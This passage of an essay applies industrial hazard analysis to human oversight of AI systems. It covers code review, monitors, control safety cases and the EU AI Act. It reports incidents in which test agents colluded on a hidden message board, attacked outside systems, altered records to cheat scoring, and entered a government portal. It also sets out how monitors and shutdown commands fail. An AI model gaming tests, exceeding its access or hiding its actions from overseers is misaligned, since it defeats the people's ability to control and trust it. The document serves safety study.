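Most of these checks don't need continual monitoring by the control-room operator. The safety engineer can compare stops and permits each morning, the maintenance manager can look at permit times once a week, and observation and reviews of changes happen away from the control room. The hatch interlock cuts the power without any action by the operator. In an early application of her approach to NASA's management of the shuttle, Leveson reports a list of 250 risks, most of which needed no continual assessment because the organisation could handle them through design or advance preparation.

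An alarm makes sense when a person has to act soon and has enough time to do so, and no automatic device can act instead. At the conveyor, for example, the feed might keep running after the hatch interlock has stopped the belt. The operator then has several minutes to shut the feed off another way before the bin overflows. EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682, two standards for alarm systems, can help the plant design that alarm and decide which existing alarms to remove.

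## Do the same gaps appear when people supervise AI systems?

Many people now supervise an AI system much as the conveyor operator supervises a belt. A programmer approves code a model has written, a doctor checks a model's reading of a scan, and remote staff send guidance to a driverless taxi that has stopped in traffic. If these jobs resemble the industrial ones, they should have the same gaps. Designers may have left some of the human work out of their plans, or relied on a human check that nobody has tested. Feedback may not reach anyone who can act on it, and some interactions may be nobody's responsibility.

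The best evidence comes from deployments where an AI system does real work and a person is assigned to approve, watch or review it. The AI incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 happened in tests and training runs, where companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards and thousands of runs went ahead without a person approving each step. Those incidents are useful evidence of how companies respond to warnings, but weaker evidence about ordinary use.

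### Who reads the code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the company had reached this target and was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

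The target measured merged changes but not the work of reading them. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
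| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the earlier figures apply to early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review then. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, and 32% of them, or about 99, had no human review, which is nine times as many. People also commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but these were a smaller share of the company's total.

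This matches the conveyor only partly. The plant's written analysis omitted clearing the chute, whereas code review was an official task that everyone knew about, but the plan left out how much of it there would be. The company did respond, mostly by giving reviews to AI and, late in the period, by approving some changes automatically. But managers had chosen to measure success by the number of merged changes, which didn't show whether anyone had read the code.

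It's less clear that the thinner review did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and the researchers found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Reverts and bug fixes also depend on someone noticing a fault, so a company where fewer people read the code may find fewer of its faults. Customers would still report the serious ones, so a hidden collapse in quality is unlikely, but a slow decline is possible.

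The study covers one company, which was keen on AI and didn't limit how much its developers could use it. A firm that adopts the tools more slowly may have time to find more reviewers.

### Has anyone tested the reviewers?

The data don't support the explanation that review became thinner because people trusted AI too much and stopped looking. After the target was set, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging, and were no less likely to receive a human review. People apparently gave AI code at least as much attention as other code, but had too much code of both kinds to review.

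Reviewers can pay attention and still miss errors, and approval rates measure neither attention nor how many errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have opened the file.

In an invented example, an AI system reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 20 wrong. One doctor accepts every reading, while another catches all 20 errors but also overrules 10 correct readings.

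| | Agrees with the AI | Errors caught | Final readings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who accepts everything | 100% | 0 of 20 | 98.0% |
| Doctor who checks | 97% | 20 of 20 | 99.0% |

A hospital that tracked only agreement would see high rates for both doctors and might prefer the first, who provides no safeguard. Their final accuracy also differs by just one percentage point, because the AI is usually right. To find out whether the check works, the hospital has to know which readings are wrong. It could mix in old scans that have confirmed diagnoses, attach wrong AI readings to some of them, and count how many the doctor corrects. If the doctor corrects 12 out of 20, the hospital should assume the check catches about 60% of such errors and design the rest of the process accordingly.

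The planted scans would have to look like ordinary work, since people look harder when they know someone is testing them. The hospital should also have doctors read some scans without AI. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a doctor missed an error because they relied on the AI or would have missed it anyway. A software company could do the same by planting known faults in pull requests and withdrawing the requests before anyone merges them.

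An AI reviewer needs such a test at least as much. According to He and colleagues, researchers are only beginning to evaluate these tools, although 84% of the company's changes went through at least one of them. If the same model writes and reviews the code, a single misunderstanding could affect both steps, as a single fault did on the Cambrian railway.

For robotaxis, the hardest part to test is what happens when many cars need help at once. Suppose one person supports 40 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. That makes 20 requests an hour, which keeps the person busy for a third of the time, so a trial on an ordinary afternoon would suggest that one person is plenty. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car asks every five minutes, the 40 cars make 480 requests an hour, enough to keep eight people constantly busy.

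This arrangement also depends on the car sending a request for help. If its software misreads a scene without registering any doubt, it sends no request, and nothing alerts the remote helper to the problem, just as nothing alerts the conveyor operator who sees "stopped, available". Uber's test operator in Tempe was at least in the car and could have looked up. A company could test for this by replaying scenes that its software is known to misread and recording how often the car sends a request. These concerns give hospitals and robotaxi companies reason to run such tests, but they don't show that either would fail them.

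### Did the warnings reach anyone?

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as AI agents, which choose and carry out their own actions, such as running code, to complete a task. The agents worked in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two staff of METR, an evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, inside a shared service that supplied them with software packages. Around 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents'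 main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

This looks like a plain case of missing feedback, but people had received several warnings. OpenAI's own technical report lists them.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw disallowed internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's significance in early July |
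| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down that day and closed the known gaps; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
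| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders stopped the tests and, on 20 July, linked the agents to the attack |

The feedback worked on 27 June, when a tool raised the alarm and people investigated and correctly identified the cause. But a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert was probably hard to distinguish from normal operation. The conveyor operator has a similar problem with a high bin level, which usually means only that a routine start is coming.

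Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The company has less of an excuse for July, when responders already had proof that agents had taken over a shared service and it restarted the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

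OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators did not examine the company's response, since its own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. They were on site for six days and worked mostly on records from 7 to 13 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

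An internal OpenAI agent, which was running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC), it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

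Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 35 hours later during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

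Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the access (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

The Medicare case supports the comparison better than the Hugging Face one, because no alert reached anybody at the time. But OpenAI had kept records of the agent's actions and could reconstruct them weeks later, whereas the conveyor had no sensor for a person, so nobody could look up how often somebody had reached into the chute. With AI systems, the feedback may exist and still go unread, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, far more than people could read.

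### Who was responsible?

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. In each incident, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

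Neither company knew that the connection was open, much as happened between the plant's maintenance and software teams. Each had a reasonable view of its own part, but nobody was checking the assumption that connected the two parts. The instructions also resembled a screen that shows the command instead of the equipment's actual state, because they described the connection as designed, and the models had no reliable report of whether it was really open or closed. Anthropic lists checking every internet connection before a test as one measure that could have prevented the incidents. That check is simple, but a named person at one of the two companies has to do it.

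The evidence about ownership at OpenAI is mixed. The company now plans to specify which teams must respond when models act against their developers' intentions, and who may pause a test, because it says such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. Security staff and researchers might each think that agents passing notes to one another is a matter for the other team. But people did take responsibility on two occasions. The on-call staff were available and gave a decision on 27 June, and responders took a compromised service offline within hours on 5 July. In June, at least, a clearer owner might have made the same decision.

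The delays varied enormously.

| Event | What went unmonitored | Time until someone able to act knew |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents' contact with outside systems | Nine days for OpenAI; at most five for Hugging Face |
| Access to the Medicare portal | The agent's actions, at both ends | At most 54 days for OpenAI; 84 for Services Australia |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, in April | Whether the test machines were offline | Roughly 12 to 16 weeks |
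| Harmful package published by a Claude model | Nothing at the registry, which scans for harmful packages | About one hour |

In the last of these incidents, a model in one of Anthropic's tests published a harmful package on a public software registry. The registry's own security systems removed it without anyone at Anthropic knowing, but 15 machines had already run the code. In another incident, the model concluded from the evidence that its target was real, and stopped. Both problems were caught, but not by safeguards that Anthropic had put in place to catch a model reaching the internet.

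A list like this overstates the typical delay, because companies compiled most of it by searching old records, and a problem that a monitor stops within a minute rarely leads to an incident report.

OpenAI says that the instructions and software surrounding its public products can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100. It also ran recorded parts of the incident through an automatic reviewer that it offers to customers, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each part. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

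These are a company's own results, some of them preliminary, and it got them by testing monitors on an incident it already understood. Still, people can replay an AI incident many times to see which monitors would have caught it, which is an advantage over most industrial equipment, where nobody can rerun a worker's near miss to test the sensors.

An alert did reach people on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, so the claim about monitoring is weaker than it sounds. A new rule for responding to alerts seems more useful. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The requirement that the conveyor software treat a lost signal as a person within reach similarly makes uncertainty a reason to stop.

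### Where does the comparison fail?

The conveyor's software can only start or stop the belt, so an analyst can go through every command. An analyst can't list every action open to an agent that can write and run code. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had been asked to research spending. In May, another agent had a spreadsheet to complete, could not open the linked files, and tried to get onto the internet to fetch them. Nobody reviewing the spreadsheet task would have listed trying to get online as a likely action.

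As at the conveyor, the trouble here started when the normal work could not go ahead. OpenAI found that the 898 tasks in its hacking test included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A designer who cannot predict what a blocked agent will do could still look for tasks that block it, and could let it report that it is stuck without penalty.

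A belt can catch someone three seconds after the start command, but the agents took days to build up their attack, so a person had time to step in. Even the fastest stage, from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters of them, took most of 13 hours. But the agents produced too many messages for one person to keep up with. They wrote 70,000 in five days, which would take 1,167 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read at one a minute. The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. People can therefore supervise such a system only through samples, summaries or automatic alerts, each of which needs its own test.

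Industrial equipment also changes after sign-off, but usually someone has altered a particular setting and can say which one. A new model can behave differently across all of its tasks at once. The three models in Anthropic's incidents had similar evidence that they had reached real systems. The oldest recognised this and carried on. Another suspected it, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading too much into three uncontrolled cases, and they do not prove that newer models are safer. But they suggest that a test of human reviewers, or of an automatic monitor, may go out of date when the model changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, three new models came out during the study period, and the logs do not record which one a developer was using.

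The last and most serious difference is that AI agents can try to hide their actions from the people supervising them. A conveyor cannot tamper with its own safeguards, and workers who tape down switches usually want to save time, not deceive the safety engineer. Agents in OpenAI's test researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scoring system to check those records for cheating, which it did not. According to METR, agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts its investigators evaluated, always on a small scale.

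OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the agents altered, but METR did not set out to verify OpenAI's claims. A plant can notice a taped-down hatch switch because the switch stops recording openings, but an agent that swaps one command for another in its own transcript leaves a record that looks complete. Whoever supervises the agent therefore needs a second record from a system that the agent cannot write to.

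## What have hazard analyses of AI deployments found?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew what had gone wrong before they looked for its causes. Since 2025, a few researchers have tried to find hazards in AI deployments before anything goes wrong, using methods that engineers developed for aircraft and industrial plants. They have mostly studied agents that write code or run experiments inside the company that built them. These agents can change the company's software, which may include the tools for testing and monitoring them. None of the researchers who studied these agents had operating records from such a deployment, so their results are lists of plausible hazards that still need checking.

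### Duties without a named owner

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues published the most detailed of these analyses, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, in June 2026, the month before the attack. They studied a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from laws, research and the public documents of real developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked how its staff could become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed the company already restricted the agent's access, monitored it automatically and had people review its code, and looked for hazards that remained.

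They used STPA, FRAM and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) in parallel. Engineers use STECA, which comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming, early in a project, when they have only a written description of how a system will operate. For each command in the description, the analyst asks who gives it, what it controls and what feedback comes back. The analyst also checks whether someone is responsible for each safety requirement and whether people who control the same thing coordinate with each other.

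AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from official sources. If the sources didn't name a person or a feedback channel, they recorded it as absent instead of guessing. Their model had 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and they found about 50 points to question about its completeness and consistency. The sources were fairly detailed about monitoring and code review but much vaguer about who sets the rules. Four duties had no named owner:

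- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks from using the model inside the company, and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the model, or giving its work to a weaker but trusted model, if people lose confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53, a California law, requires the quarterly summaries and incident reports. It gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

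The sources also describe software that limits the agent's access and commands, but they don't identify who writes the limits. This matters because reviewers look at one code change at a time. If managers grant the agent one small exception a week, each may look harmless, and nobody is responsible for noticing the combined effect of 50 exceptions.

These gaps are in documents, and a company may have assigned each of these duties to someone without saying so publicly. But OpenAI decided after the attack to specify who may pause a test, which suggests that such gaps can also exist in practice.

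Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand a model's deployment, by allowing temporary use before a full audit, but that no one is named who can reduce it. In their own table, however, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling, so the gap seems narrower than they suggest. The documents don't specify who can pull back a model already in use when people begin to doubt it.

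### A stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a simpler diagram with three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent, which controls the company's code. The diagram has seven commands, including one the safety staff use to shut down a running copy of the agent. The researchers traced what happens if that command comes too late.

| Stage of the analysis | Result |
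|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's infrastructure or code |
| Hazard | Safeguards do not match what the model can do, or how independently it works |
| Unsafe control action | Safety staff shut down the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Cause: slow decision | Staff recognise the danger, but the approval procedure takes too long |
| Cause: delayed feedback | A warning exists, but it waits in a queue or gets lost on the way |
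| Requirements | Detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model; if the agent works faster than people can intervene, slow it down or hold back its output |

A hypothetical example shows why the delays matter. Suppose the agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into a four-hour session. The monitor examines the session when it ends, and a person sees the alert 30 minutes later (about the delay given in the public documents). Getting approval to shut down the agent takes another hour, so the command arrives five hours and twenty minutes after the change. By then the session is over, so there may be nothing left to stop, and other software may already be using the changed code.

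Nothing failed in this example, and even instant approval would save only one hour. Holding back the agent's changes until the monitor has checked them would help much more, because the length of the delay would then matter less. The generic company's software blocks some risky actions immediately, so this scenario applies to the actions it lets through.

The analysts' choices affected what they found. One hazard on their list is an agent working faster than people can detect and intervene. It seems to fit the late command better than the hazard they linked to that command in the table. As a result, someone who searched their tables for commands related to the speed hazard would miss the late command.

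The diagram also has only one agent, which is a more serious omission. The researchers condensed their results into 35 general scenarios, and none describes agents passing messages to each other, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Yet the description the researchers wrote for STECA mentions that models might discover unmonitored channels, because Anthropic had already acknowledged that danger. They kept the STPA diagram coarse to make it manageable, and it omitted this known hazard. A diagram with two agents might have prompted the researchers to ask what could pass between the agents.

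Carlucci and colleagues also used language models. One proposed about 250 scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another grouped these into the general scenarios. The researchers warn that using the models could have skewed which scenarios they considered and doesn't guarantee full coverage. They also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. This is consistent with the weak reliability Hulme, Stanton and colleagues measured when people used STPA twice on the same system.

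### How safeguards can weaken during normal work

The team used FRAM to ask whether ordinary variations could cause a loss of control even if everyone did their job. They modelled six functions, including writing code, monitoring the agent and setting the rules for its use. The decision to accept a code change was especially important. The reviewer has to combine the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitor's risk score, which may arrive after the change has been merged.

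Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this arrangement could deteriorate. One is that safeguards loosen together. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's restrictions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make all of them under the same pressure to save time. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes. All three would miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those changes. If each comes to miss 20%, all three would miss 0.8%, which is eight times as many.

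This pattern has the best outside support. At the software company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues, human review became thinner as the number of pull requests grew. The pattern is dangerous because monitoring or access restrictions loosen at the same time, but their study doesn't show that this happened.

A new model can also make monitoring suddenly out of date. Staff may have set the alert thresholds for the old model's behavior, and the new one may behave differently. This is easier to manage than gradual loosening because the company knows the date of the change and can test the monitors on the new model before giving employees access.

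The agent's own code can also become the standard for judging its later work, which is harder to notice. Before each task, the agent reads the company's existing code, including the code, tests and documentation it has added over the preceding months. If it habitually fails to check whether a user's access has expired, its tests may omit that check too, and a reviewer who compares new code with old will find that they match. The company would need some tests that people had written separately, and a rule that the agent cannot change them.

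Finally, the agent's explanation can influence the reviewer. Because it arrives with the code, the reviewer may check only whether the code does what the explanation describes, and not what else it does. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The extra comments that He and colleagues found on AI-written changes don't rule this out, because a reviewer can comment at length and still accept the agent's account of the code. A company could test for the effect by planting faults in some changes, hiding the explanation from half of the reviewers, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

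The researchers also reported discarding two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was just ordinary software quality management. The remaining four are more credible because the team was willing to reject its own ideas. But the researchers worked from public documents, which describe work as imagined, whereas FRAM is meant for studying work as done. They had no evidence of how often any of the patterns occurs, and they didn't rank them.

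FRAM also assumes that people and equipment perform as well as they can in imperfect conditions. An agent that changes its behaviour to avoid a monitor does not fit that assumption. The four patterns could occur even if every model were honest, but deliberate evasion needs separate analysis. The team's STPA covers part of it, with general scenarios in which feedback is fabricated or an agent acts quickly before a shutdown takes effect.

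To find out whether the patterns are real, Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track operating data such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of AI-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, the researchers suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence.

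### What did STPA add to an existing safety argument?

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, by Korbak and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The sketch covers an agent that does research inside an AI company and can use confidential code and the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The company's safeguards include a less capable model that monitors the agent, a person who audits suspicious work, and a team that can shut everything down. Mylius listed 18 hazards and, as a demonstration, focused on the agent sending confidential data outside the company.

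The analysis added causes involving people and management. In one scenario, the team detects an attempt to send out code but delays the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish the research. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the human auditor wrongly clears suspicious work and nobody gives a second opinion.

In a third scenario, software orders a reset of the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact. Nothing checks whether the reset worked, so the rest of the system carries on as if it had. This resembles the conveyor screen that changed to "inhibited" as soon as the operator clicked.

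Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is probably true, but the comparison doesn't test it. Korbak and colleagues had not tried to list every hazard in their sketch, as Mylius acknowledges, so any careful second look would probably have added some. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The company was hypothetical, so nobody could check whether its security staff would have lacked the authority to order a shutdown.

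A company could run the missing test with one or two people. Mylius proposes that they learn STPA, apply it to a single threat, compare the results with what the company's current process finds, and track the cost. As a precedent, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but people with an interest in the method made the assessment in hindsight, since John Thomas co-wrote both the STPA Handbook and the account of the pilot.

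*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for other analysts to use, rather than a thorough analysis of one system. STAMP is Leveson's theory of accidents, on which STPA is based. The prompts link features of AI, such as its speed or capacity to deceive, to ways a person could lose control of it. For example, an analyst might consider whether the organisation has come to depend on the AI so much that nobody would be willing to switch it off.

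One table-based hazard analysis considered a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an agent to search private chats for bomb plots. One of its scenarios illustrates how human intervention can itself be unsafe. The agent learns that certain patterns in the data predict a plot better than the words its supervisors told it to look for. A supervisor notices unflagged chats that contain those words, concludes that the agent is malfunctioning, and orders it back to the word list. The agent then misses more plots than before. The supervisor has accurate information about the flags but a wrong process model of why they are missing.

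Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, and many of its prompts were relevant. However, they had written both the table and the example, and they didn't compare their approach with any other. They considered only people who directly control a system containing AI while it is in use. They left out training, management and regulation, and interactions between several agents, so their table would not have prompted an analyst to consider the message board at OpenAI.

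All three analyses include the possibility that people will recognise a danger but act too late. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had been independent. Fillingham worked on two of the papers, and both cite Mylius's analysis and acknowledge advice from Mylius.

### Analyses in health care

Hospitals offer a better chance to test such findings, because the people who use the equipment can take part. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to study the interaction between doctors and the AI that helps them make diagnoses. It excludes faults in the AI and its data.

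Two of the five hazards are that the doctor relies too heavily on the AI and that the doctor distrusts it too much. Listing both is sensible, because a safeguard against one can make the other worse. If a hospital keeps reminding doctors that the AI makes mistakes, they may catch more of its errors but also overrule more of its correct readings.

Hagiwara and colleagues derive requirements from these hazards, but simply reversing a hazard can produce a requirement that gives a designer nothing to build. For example, "the doctor relies too heavily on the system" becomes "the doctor must not rely too heavily on the system". They also propose a screen that shows several explanations of the AI's result, produced by different methods, and they treat disagreement between the explanations as a warning. This gives the doctor some of the missing feedback, but explanations can agree on a wrong diagnosis,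 so the screen is no substitute for testing the doctors.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes adding a model of the human operator to STPA. The model covers what the operator knows and intends, and what they expect the system to do. The analyst then looks for unclear or late information, mistaken beliefs about the system, and errors in written or spoken instructions. The instructions are part of the system under study, so the analyst can't assume they are right.

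*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* examines a radiotherapy machine that adapts treatment as it proceeds. The paper doesn't present the machine as an AI system, but the researchers' way of working would also suit an analysis of one. Four medical physicists led the STPA with a team from a hospital that had recently installed two of the machines. The hospital team included two physicists and two radiation therapists who worked with the machines, and other staff joined when necessary. Therapists can describe which steps people skip on a busy day, which researchers couldn't learn from an AI company's published safety framework.

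### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves a safety function in products such as medical devices. Three of the Act's articles deal with risk management and human oversight.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Provider of the system | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse; reduce them; test the system |
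| 14: human oversight | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it |
| 26: use | Organisation that uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; suspend it and inform the provider if it may present a risk; keep its logs for at least six months |

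The EU postponed these duties in the July 2026 amendment that also moves AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act doesn't require providers to use STPA or any other method, and Article 9 doesn't explicitly require them to analyse interactions between the system and the work around it. Article 9 mentions interaction only when it covers the combined effects of the Act's own requirements. A regulator could still argue that a dangerous interaction is a reasonably foreseeable risk, which the provider must identify. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from their interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers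 to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

An internal coding agent would usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice covers loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. Carlucci and colleagues think that neither this code nor California's SB 53 defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight.

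Where the high-risk rules apply, they address several of the gaps the analysts found. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which the security staff in Mylius's analysis lacked. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but it sets no limit on how long it can take for a person to learn that they should stop it. The three articles don't explicitly require anyone to measure how well the overseers perform.
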